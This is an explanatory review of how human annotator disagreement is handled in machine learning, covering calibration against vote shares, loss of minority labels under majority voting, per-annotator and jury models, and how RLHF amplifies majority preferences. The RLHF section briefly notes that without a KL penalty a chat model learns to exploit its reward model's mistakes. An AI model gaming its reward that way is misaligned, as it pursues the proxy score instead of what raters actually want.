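| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8 | 10.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions), EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
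| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions), ViT-S/16 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions), ResNet-18 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

The target used for fitting mattered more than the flexibility of the method. Dirichlet calibration fitted to majority labels had an error of 11.6% on ChaosNLI with RoBERTa, slightly worse than ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting to one vote per item did about as well as fitting to the full vote shares in all eight cases. Single votes are cheap to collect, and they work because the method estimates only one number from the whole dataset, but each vote must come from a randomly chosen person.

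Smoothing the majority labels is riskier because it assumes the model is unsure roughly as often as people disagree. It worked well in most cases but barely helped one of the skin-lesion models.

The skin-lesion results are weaker evidence than the others because the dermatologists are simulated. Tao and colleagues generated the votes from a table of how often doctors confuse one condition with another. Every image with the same consensus diagnosis therefore has the same chance of disagreement, no matter how clear the lesion looks.

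True-label ECE can also hide errors on individual items, because it still averages over items with similar confidence. Suppose 95% of people call one comment toxic and 55% call another toxic. A model that says "toxic, 75%" for both has a true-label ECE of zero, because an average of 75% of people agree with it. But its confidence is 20 points too low for the near-unanimous comment and 20 points too high for the nearly even one.

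This also happens in practice. When Tao and colleagues applied isotonic regression to RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, it reduced the model's true-label ECE to 2.7%. But the model's Brier error, which covers all the answers and not just the top one, was 0.549, slightly worse than the 0.537 from ordinary temperature scaling.

### When does calibrating to accuracy help?

In *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested two visual question answering models on VQA 2.0. BEiT3 had a VQA accuracy of 0.842 and the older LXMERT had 0.671, but their average distances from the human distribution were almost the same, at 0.436 and 0.448. The two accuracies come from different subsets of questions, though the subsets had similar levels of human uncertainty.

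They then tried two temperatures for each model, one chosen to minimise ECE and one chosen to bring the probabilities closer to people's answers:

| Model and calibration | Temperature | ECE | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT3, none | 1 | 0.094 | 0.436 | 1.70 |
| BEiT3, towards accuracy | 0.6 | 0.039 | 0.488 | 3.23 |
| BEiT3, towards people | 2.0 | not reported | 0.340 | 0.65 |
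| LXMERT, none | 1 | 0.066 | 0.448 | 1.89 |
| LXMERT, towards accuracy | 1.05 | 0.065 | 0.442 | 1.77 |
| LXMERT, towards people | 2.0 | not reported | 0.354 | 0.73 |

Calibrating to accuracy made BEiT3 worse at matching the distribution of people's answers and LXMERT very slightly better. BEiT3's confidence had been too low for its accuracy, so the correction raised it. VQA accuracy makes an upward correction more likely because it gives full credit to an answer that only four of ten people gave, and a model calibrated to that score should be 100% confident in that answer.

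The human distribution in this experiment is based on annotators' confidence rather than on vote share. Annotators said whether they were confident in their answers, and Lan and colleagues turned "yes", "maybe" and "no" into 1, 0.5 and 0.01. They averaged these values for each distinct answer, so the number of people who gave an answer didn't affect its score. In their worked example with four annotators, one person confidently answers "blue", while two answer "blue and gray", one of them less confidently. "Blue" gets 0.36 and "blue and gray" gets 0.27, although their vote shares are 25% and 50%.

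By the same method, if nine people confidently said "white" and one confidently said "beige", each answer would get 50%. This makes the target much flatter than the vote shares whenever most people agree, so a high temperature would fit the target well even if it moved the model away from the votes. The experiment is good evidence that the best temperature depends on the reference, but the distances don't measure how well either model matched the vote shares.

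Calibrating to majority labels can also bring a model's predictions closer to the distribution of human ratings. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five people had rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier error of 0.294 against the share of raters who chose each rating. Temperature scaling, again using only majority labels, reduced the error to 0.182. A 12-parameter correction fitted to the rater shares reduced it to 0.144, and training on soft labels before applying that correction reduced it to 0.137.

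Five votes are a noisy sample, so even a model that predicted the wider group of annotators' split exactly would have an error of about 0.069. Temperature scaling therefore closed half of the gap that any model could close. It closed 63% of that gap on a dataset about irony and 27% on one about abuse directed at chatbots.

Unlike BEiT3, Bisharat and colleagues' model started out overconfident even by the standard of the majority label, so the correction flattened its probabilities and brought them closer to the human shares. The same was true of the real models that Tao and colleagues tested. Calibrating to the majority answer helps overconfident models, but it doesn't flatten their probabilities enough to match the human shares. If a model's confidence is below its accuracy, the same procedure sharpens its probabilities and can move them away from the human shares.

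### Does confidence reveal which questions divide people?

Good average calibration doesn't let a moderator use a model's uncertainty to find the comments that people would disagree about. Bisharat and colleagues used the entropy of their model's probabilities to pick out contested comments, and it scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did no better after calibration. Training on soft labels didn't help either, in contrast to Kohli's results, perhaps partly because five votes are too few to identify contested comments reliably.

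Language models that haven't been trained for the task do only a little better. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label the emotion in 2,000 online comments. They sampled 40 answers per comment and compared the spread with that of the human labels. The correlation between model and human entropy ranged from 0.20 to 0.24, while a much smaller model trained on the same dataset reached 0.47. Temperature scaling reduced GPT-5.4-mini's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human labels only slightly, from 0.558 to 0.546. Each comment had just three to five human labels, spread over 28 categories, so no model could have achieved a very high correlation.

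Asking a model to state its confidence gives mixed results. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared the stated confidence of six models with the spread of five people's politeness ratings. No correlation was larger than 0.14, and the only statistically significant ones were in the wrong direction, with models more confident where people disagreed more.

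In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three models marked students' work, and all three were less confident when human markers disagreed. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 91% when the markers were unanimous and 83% when they were split. Gemini Lite's fell only from 99% to 98%. Marking usually follows a set standard, so this may partly reflect how hard the work was to mark rather than differences in the markers' values.

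A drop of eight points is probably too small. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured how often 13 language models agreed with a held-out human coder. In studies where human coders were fairly consistent, average agreement was about 0.89 on texts where two other coders agreed and 0.66 on texts where they didn't. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because no single answer can match people who disagree. But if a model stated 89% confidence on every text, its confidence would be about right on the clear texts and 23 points too high on the disputed ones.

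## What happens to minority judgements when labels are aggregated?

Merging several people's answers into a single hard label discards the minority's answers. Before that step, some dissenters are never asked, and researchers remove others as unreliable. Even if a model learns a minority answer, it may be scored as wrong on the test set.

### Where dissenters drop out

Suppose one annotator in ten belongs to a group that a comment insults, and a developer shows the comment to five annotators chosen at random. There is a 59% chance that nobody from the group sees it, and less than a 1% chance that the group makes up a majority of the five. Asking more people raises the chance that someone from the group takes part but further lowers the chance that the group decides the label.

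Developers remove annotators whose work looks poor. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab, which crowd workers labelled "hateful", "offensive" or "normal". In a trial round, 621 people labelled 20 posts each, and the researchers kept the 253 they considered accurate. A trial like this can remove people who were guessing, but also people who sincerely draw the line between offensive and hateful somewhere else.

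Other filters don't depend on agreement. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from 123 people and removed 19 of them for signs of low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. They found that a diverse group of raters disagrees much more, which makes agreement with the others a poor test of the quality of a rater's work.

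Merging annotators' votes into a single majority label also discards minority judgements. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When annotators labelled disgust in online comments, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of 1,481 annotators also had very low agreement with the majority. White annotators in that dataset had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a difference that was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

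Low agreement doesn't prove that an annotator holds a distinct view, since careless people also disagree with the majority. The sentiment annotators labelled only about 40 items each, so their individual scores are noisy too.

The test set usually contains only majority labels. Mathew and colleagues set aside 919 posts on which the three annotators chose three different labels, so the most disputed posts don't appear in the test. For the remaining posts, the correct answer is the label that at least two annotators chose.

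### Three models trained on HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses this dataset to test whether different training methods can preserve the minority's judgements. The annotators disagreed on about half the posts, including 950 of the roughly 1,900 in the test set. Posts with three-way splits had been removed, so every remaining disagreement is 2–1. In 405 of the 950 (42.6%), the annotators were split between "hateful" and "offensive".

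Muhumuza and colleagues describe disagreement as concentrated at the boundary between hate and offence. That boundary accounted for 43% of disputes, more than the third that an even spread over the three pairs of labels would give, but the other 57% were about whether a post was normal. Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of posts with the majority label "offensive", compared with 50.5% for "hateful" and 35.5% for "normal". The higher rate for "offensive" is partly to be expected, because it is the middle category and people can disagree with it in two directions.

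The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model that developers often adapt for classification. The first learned from hard labels and the second from soft labels, which turned a 2–1 split into 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. It classified new posts by averaging the probabilities from these outputs.

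| Result on test posts | Hard labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, hateful/offensive disputes | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with majority label "offensive" | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
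| Share of answers matching the minority label, disputed posts | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Average confidence when wrong, hateful/offensive disputes | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Accuracy was 22 points lower on disputed posts for the first two models and 28 points lower for the third. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't restore what majority voting discards, and that developers should change how they collect labels. They recommend using a graded scale of harm, putting warnings on disputed posts, and recruiting annotators from the communities the posts target and giving them fair pay and mental-health support.

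### What accuracy on disputed posts measures

The accuracy figures alone can't support that conclusion, because "accurate" here means agreeing with the majority. A model that was 100% accurate on the disputed posts would never give the dissenting annotator's answer. If one of the training methods had closed the gap, it would have represented the majority's judgements better and not the minority's.

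The share of answers matching the minority label is more relevant. If a model copied the label of one randomly chosen annotator on each disputed post, it would match the minority label a third of the time. The three models came close to that, at 29% to 31%. However, a model may also pick the minority label by mistake.

Muhumuza and colleagues state that roughly 70% of answers on disputed posts matched the majority, which conflicts with their own accuracy figures. The hard-label model matched the majority on 58% of these posts and the minority on 29%. On the remaining 13%, it apparently gave a label that none of the three people who labelled the post had chosen.

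Three votes are also too few to show how a wider group would divide. Suppose a share $p$ of all potential annotators would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. If three random annotators split 2–1, the chance that "hateful" has the two votes is

$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p) + 3p(1-p)^2} = p$$

If the wider group is split 60/40, a model that always gives the more popular answer will match the majority label on only 60% of the 2–1 splits. An accuracy of 58% on disputed posts could therefore come from a good model and closely divided posts, or from a poor model and posts with a clearer majority. Some of the 22-point drop would occur even with a perfect model.

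The soft labels have the same problem. Every disputed post has the target 0.67/0.33, whether the wider split is 55/45 or 95/5. In Kohli's experiments on inference, three votes per item gave only about half the available improvement in identifying disputed items. Muhumuza and colleagues judged the soft-label model mainly by its top answer, although soft labels are meant to improve the probabilities.

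The third model seems to have done poorly on disputed posts because it mostly stopped choosing the middle category, "offensive", rather than because it failed on them in general. It was right on only 24.5% of the disputed posts with the majority label "offensive", but the published counts imply that it was right on about 71% of those with the majority label "normal", compared with 57% for the hard-label model.

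The confidence figures are better evidence that training on majority labels makes models overconfident. When the hard-label model was wrong about a hateful/offensive dispute, its average confidence was 0.71, although at most one of the three annotators agreed with its answer. The other two models were less confident, at 0.65 and 0.50. But even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident on its errors alone, and averaging 106 outputs tends to lower confidence on every post. To show that the third model is better calibrated, one would also need to know its confidence on the posts it got right.

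### Carelessness or different standards?

HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues used these highlights to test whether disagreement came from careless reading. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This suggests that people noticed the same language but disagreed about how bad it was.

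The way Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights makes their overlap much weaker evidence of what each person was thinking when they voted. They asked for highlights only after the vote, on posts that the majority had found hateful or offensive, and told annotators to justify the final label. Someone who had voted "offensive" might therefore have been marking the words that made the post "hateful", and some of the people highlighting hadn't voted on the post at all. Even highlights that people made to explain their own votes couldn't rule out that someone had read the post carefully but misunderstood the definition of hate speech.

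*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with the HateXplain labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and considered the label problematic in 335 cases, including posts labelled "normal" that insulted people for their identity. They reviewed only these posts, and two people's judgement is not a neutral standard. Still, the disputes in HateXplain probably include both mistakes and real differences in standards, and three votes per post aren't enough to tell them apart.

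### Predicting each annotator

A model with one output per annotator can preserve minority answers if the developer keeps the outputs separate. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested this design on 27,665 posts from Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. The outputs share most of the network, so each one benefits from posts that its annotator never saw. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for an ordinary model and 158 for 18 separate models.

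The scores here are F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and has a maximum of 100. The shared model scored 63.2 at predicting individual annotators' labels, compared with 60.9 for the separate models. The majority vote of its outputs also predicted the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels did, by 59.5 to 57.3. The split among its outputs tracked real disagreement between annotators better than the majority-trained model's confidence did. A moderator could use that split to decide which posts need human review.

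Muhumuza and colleagues say that their third model follows this method, but it averages the outputs' probabilities, whereas Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took a vote across the outputs. Both methods produce a single label, which can erase the minority's judgements again. Comparing each output with the labels of the annotator it represents would be a fairer test of whether the model had learned those judgements.

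The design also needs many labels from each person. On a dataset about emotions with 82 annotators, it did worse than majority training on four of six emotions. After the researchers removed the 29 annotators with the fewest labels, it did better on four of the six, although the ranges of scores still overlapped. This step excludes people because they contributed fewer labels, just as Muhumuza and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 50 training posts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids some of this problem by grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one output per group. It reports better results than either majority labels or one model per annotator, and less computation than one model per annotator. The method still combines the groups' predictions at the end, so a user sees the minority view only if the developer also shows the separate predictions.

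### Choosing whose judgement counts

Predicting how each annotator would label an item lets a developer decide openly whose judgement should determine the label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a moderator fills twelve jury seats by specifying characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for many juries with the same composition and uses the median result. It can also report how often the juries reached different verdicts and find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the decision.

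Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. An ordinary model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding group characteristics reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each person's identity reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from learning about individuals, much as past answers were more useful than demographics in the LeWiDi competition. The ordinary model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.87 for White annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

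The researchers also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators, which was 74% White. Using these juries instead of an ordinary classifier changed 14% of the decisions. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. A jury can also overrule its own minority, and the jurors' votes are predictions based on people who never saw the comment.

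Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give priority to the people a comment targets, because they bear the harm and often understand the context best. Their system first predicts which group a comment is about, then predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. On the same toxicity data, it reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. For comments that members of the group had found at least somewhat offensive, it reduced the error from 0.96 to 0.80. The first step identified the targeted groups exactly in only 58% of the 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand.

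This approach could treat a group as if all its members agreed. Fleisig and colleagues warn against this, and their system also predicts how much members of a group disagree. They found that demographic details and survey answers about people's online experiences predicted ratings equally well, and that combining them improved the predictions. They recommend using the system to find comments that need more human judgements, rather than to replace recruiting people from the group.

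The DICES data show how often a majority can overrule people who see a problem. After removing 19 low-quality raters, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 ratings for each of 350 conversations. An expert's label differed from the majority's on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Any raters who judged a conversation in that 30% unsafe were outvoted, even though the expert agreed with them.

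The experts also define the rating guidelines, so their labels reflect one organisation's standard, and the 34% figure can't be read as the majority's error rate. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot, so disputes were probably more common than in ordinary use. Even with 104 ratings per conversation, Aroyo and colleagues say separating sincere differences from error needs more work. Muhumuza and colleagues cite DICES as early support for graded scales, but its raters chose between "yes", "no" and "unsure". *SimBench* (2025) has since used a larger DICES set, with 990 conversations, to test whether language models can simulate human judgements.

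### Scoring against every annotator

A test can also count the people who disagree with a model's answer. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that tests should do this even for tasks that seem objective, because disagreement can come from the annotator, the data or the context. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a method that tries to remove errors before counting disagreement. It compares a model's answer with each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked many times.

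To estimate how often people depart from their primary label, the method uses questions that annotators answered twice. With two possible answers, a person who departs from it with probability $f$ will give two different answers with probability $r = 2f(1-f)$. Solving for $f$, and then correcting an observed vote share $p$, gives

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}, \qquad p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

If people change their answers 18% of the time, the error rate $f$ is 10%. Correcting for these errors changes a 60/40 split to 62.5/37.5, so most of the disagreement remains. But a 90/10 split becomes 100/0, because errors alone could explain the minority. Applying the same error rate to every question would therefore erase a sincere minority of one in ten. To reduce this risk, the researchers estimate separate rates for questions with different levels of disagreement.

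The researchers measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Published models reached 0.95 on a well-known set of online comments. When the researchers scored against people's primary labels, even a hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label correctly reached only 0.73. They treat 0.73 as the highest possible score, but a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who found them toxic could score higher than one that gave only yes-or-no answers.

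This score shows how many people would reject a decision, which ordinary accuracy hides. Like vote-share credit, though, it still favours the majority answer.

### When majority labels work well

The same correction made little difference on traditional tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people mostly agree on the answer and those who don't have usually made a mistake. Majority voting is useful here because independent errors tend to cancel out. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%.

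Majority labels can also work reasonably well on a more sensitive task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six crowd workers label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. An expert then labelled 120 of these comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, higher than the 0.47 between workers, which suggests that some of the workers' disagreement was error. But there was only one expert, so the result could also reflect a standard that the expert shared with most of the workers.

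Some of the disagreement came from how the researchers asked the question. In an early trial with a single question about hostility, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. They then asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Agreement on the final label rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. Workers agreed more about the subject of a comment than about whether it was negative, so a developer could reasonably use majority labels for the first question and keep all the votes for the second.

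## What does training on human preferences do with a divided public?

Chatbots learn much of their behaviour from comparisons instead of labels. People read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to score responses to requests, with higher scores for the responses people prefer. Finally, they train the chat model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the chat model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

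The reward model can preserve a split among the people who did the comparing. The last stage of training then exaggerates it.

### How 80% becomes 99.9999%

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into a predicted share:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

Developers fit the rewards with log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so the best fit predicts exactly $p$. This happens when the gap between the rewards is

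$$r(y) - r(y') = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is 1.39 if 80% of people prefer $y$, 0.20 if 55% do, and zero if people are evenly split, so at this point it still contains all the information about the split.

Now write $q_0$ for the chat model's starting probabilities and $q$ for its probabilities after training. The last stage maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Rearranging this objective gives

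$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,KL(q\,\|\,q_0) = -\beta\,KL(q\,\|\,q^*) + \text{constant}, \qquad q^*(y) \propto q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is highest when $q = q^*$, the same form of optimum as for the vote-share rewards earlier. Substituting the reward gap gives the result that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*:

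$$q(y) \propto q_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

The other response gets the same expression with $1-p$ in place of $p$. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one response, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a model that starts out equally likely to give either response, those odds become $4^{10}$, or about a million to 1, so the model gives the majority response 99.9999% of the time.

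| Share who prefer the response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With more than two responses, the outcome depends on how far the leader is ahead of its closest rival. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry pattern and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts out equally likely to give each answer would end up giving the leading policy about 99.996% of the time. With the same 55% support against a single rival at 45%, it would give the leading policy only 88% of the time.

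Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum.

### What the formula assumes

The share $p$ describes the people who made the comparisons, and they may not resemble the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". The formula also measures raters' preferences between responses, not their opinions on the question. If most raters prefer a response that sets out both sides of the abortion debate, training will amplify that response.

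The derivation assumes that the reward model fits every individual vote perfectly. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which makes a 55% preference look unanimous. The value of $\beta$ also means little without the scale of the rewards, since halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

The model's starting probabilities matter most when people are closely divided. If 55% of people prefer a response that the model initially gives only 10% of the time, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ is to give it about 45% of the time, so the less popular response still appears more often. If people are evenly split, training leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, however lopsided they are.

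Finally, the formula describes an optimum, and real training may stop well before reaching it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that stopping early can't fully solve the problem because training still moves the model toward a skewed target. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost vanish, "preference collapse". Stopping early could leave a model much less extreme than the table suggests, so only measurements can show how close a given model has come to the optimum.

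### Where the 99% claim comes from

One measurement often appears in support of this theory. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state that a "recent study" found that RLHF models give over 99% probability to majority opinions. They don't name the study. Xiao and colleagues had made a similar claim the year before, that language models often give over 99% probability to the dominant opinion, and they cite Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*

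Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and recorded the probability of each option. One of the nine, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, "typically assigns > 0.99 probability to one of the options". Its answers came closest to the most common views among liberals and moderates, including 99% approval of Joe Biden, and were not necessarily the ones most Americans chose. Santurkar and colleagues call its behaviour "quite unique".

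So a result about one model and "one of the options" became a claim about RLHF models and majority opinions. The result fits the amplification formula but can't be used to test it, because the preference data behind text-davinci-003 are not public. The raters may have leaned the same way as the model. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's models resemble the crowdworkers that OpenAI described in an earlier paper, but they don't conclude that the raters caused the lean.

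### Paying separately for variety

A developer could try to avoid amplification by setting $\beta$ to 1, but this would also keep the model close to its starting point. Suppose the model gives a good response only 10% of the time, and 80% of people prefer it to the alternative. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises the good response's frequency to 31%, compared with 99.999% for $\beta = 0.1$.

The two effects are tied together because the KL penalty does two jobs. It can be split into an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, and a cross-entropy term, which penalises it for writing things that the starting model would rarely write. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight:

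$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) + \alpha H(q) + \beta\sum_y q(y)\log q_0(y)$$

The best policy is now

$$q(y) \propto q_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

Ordinary RLHF is the special case $\alpha = \beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the good response in the example above rises from 10% to 76%, close to the 80% of people who prefer it. From an even start, the majority response would appear this often:

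| Entropy weight α, with β = 0.1 | 55% support | 80% support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 55% | 80% |

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. They compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with DPO at a raised temperature, the usual way of getting more varied text. Temperature normally acts on one token at a time, so a few unlikely choices can make a whole response incoherent. When asked for short stories about a doctor, the ordinary DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia, and at a high temperature it produced fragments of code and random words. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures.

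Variety also helped with difficult maths. Given 128 attempts at each of the hardest problems in a set of grade-school questions, a model trained with the new method beat one trained with ordinary DPO by 10%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because the most likely approach usually works on them. The new method also improved calibration on factual multiple-choice tests. These experiments show that the entropy weight controls variety, but they don't compare the model's answers with the shares of people who held each view.

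Xiao and colleagues' method, which also adds an entropy term, comes closer to that test. It reduced the KL divergence between the chat model and the preferences implied by its reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But because the comparison is with a reward model, the improvement would carry over to people only as far as the reward model represents them.

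### Is some amplification useful?

Slocum and colleagues don't recommend fully proportional output. They tried values of $\alpha$ up to 1.1 and found that a middle setting worked best, because quality fell as variety increased. They suggest that noise in the ratings is one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and they cite the view that much of this disagreement is random error.

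If raters disagree only because some of them make mistakes, a developer should want some amplification of the majority preference. Suppose one response is better, but each rater notices this only 60% of the time. A model that matched the raters would give the worse response 40% of the time. Ordinary training with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces that to about 2%, for the same reason that a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter.

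The same arithmetic applies when 60% of people hold one value and 40% another. Training uses a single $\beta$ for every request, so it sharpens a split among raters by the same amount whether the split comes from mistakes or sincere disagreement. Whether this is desirable depends on why raters disagree.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked into this using two datasets of comparisons with several raters per pair. They counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and recorded the apparent causes, of which a pair could have several:

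| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Most of these disputes are about taste, not rater mistakes or moral values. In a typical case, one person wanted a 53-word answer on whether to give a gold or silver necklace, and another wanted 356 words. Amplifying the majority preference here would produce a chatbot that nearly always writes long answers. That would annoy people who like short ones, but it is less serious than silencing a political view. The moral disagreements are mainly about refusals and safety, such as whether to answer a question about physically disciplining a pet.

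These figures weaken the case for treating disagreement as noise, but don't refute it. The researchers were inferring the raters' reasons, and their own agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Raters can also disagree about a pair of answers for a sensible reason, such as length, while individual raters still change their minds from one day to the next.

### Reward models that miss the disagreement

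The amplification formula favorably assumes that the reward model predicts a small gap when people are closely divided. Zhang and colleagues found that real reward models often don't. They trained one to predict average helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer2, where raters use a scale from 1 to 5. Its predicted ratings for two responses differed by 1.57 points on pairs that raters agreed about, 1.34 on pairs where raters had strong preferences in both directions, and only 0.86 on pairs that most raters considered a tie. The gap for strong disagreement was therefore much closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

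Keeping every rater's vote didn't solve this. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all the MultiPref votes made less confident predictions overall, but they still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. Less confident predictions from the reward model also offer little protection against the last stage of training. On pairs that most raters called a tie, this model predicted an average share of 58% for the response it scored higher. If both responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the last stage turns a 58% share into 96%.

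Zhang and colleagues instead predict a distribution of rewards. One version trains on all of the votes. It outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and uses them to predict how many raters will call a pair of responses a tie, prefer one slightly, or prefer one strongly. Another version predicts what share of raters will give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if it is likely to get both 1s and 5s.

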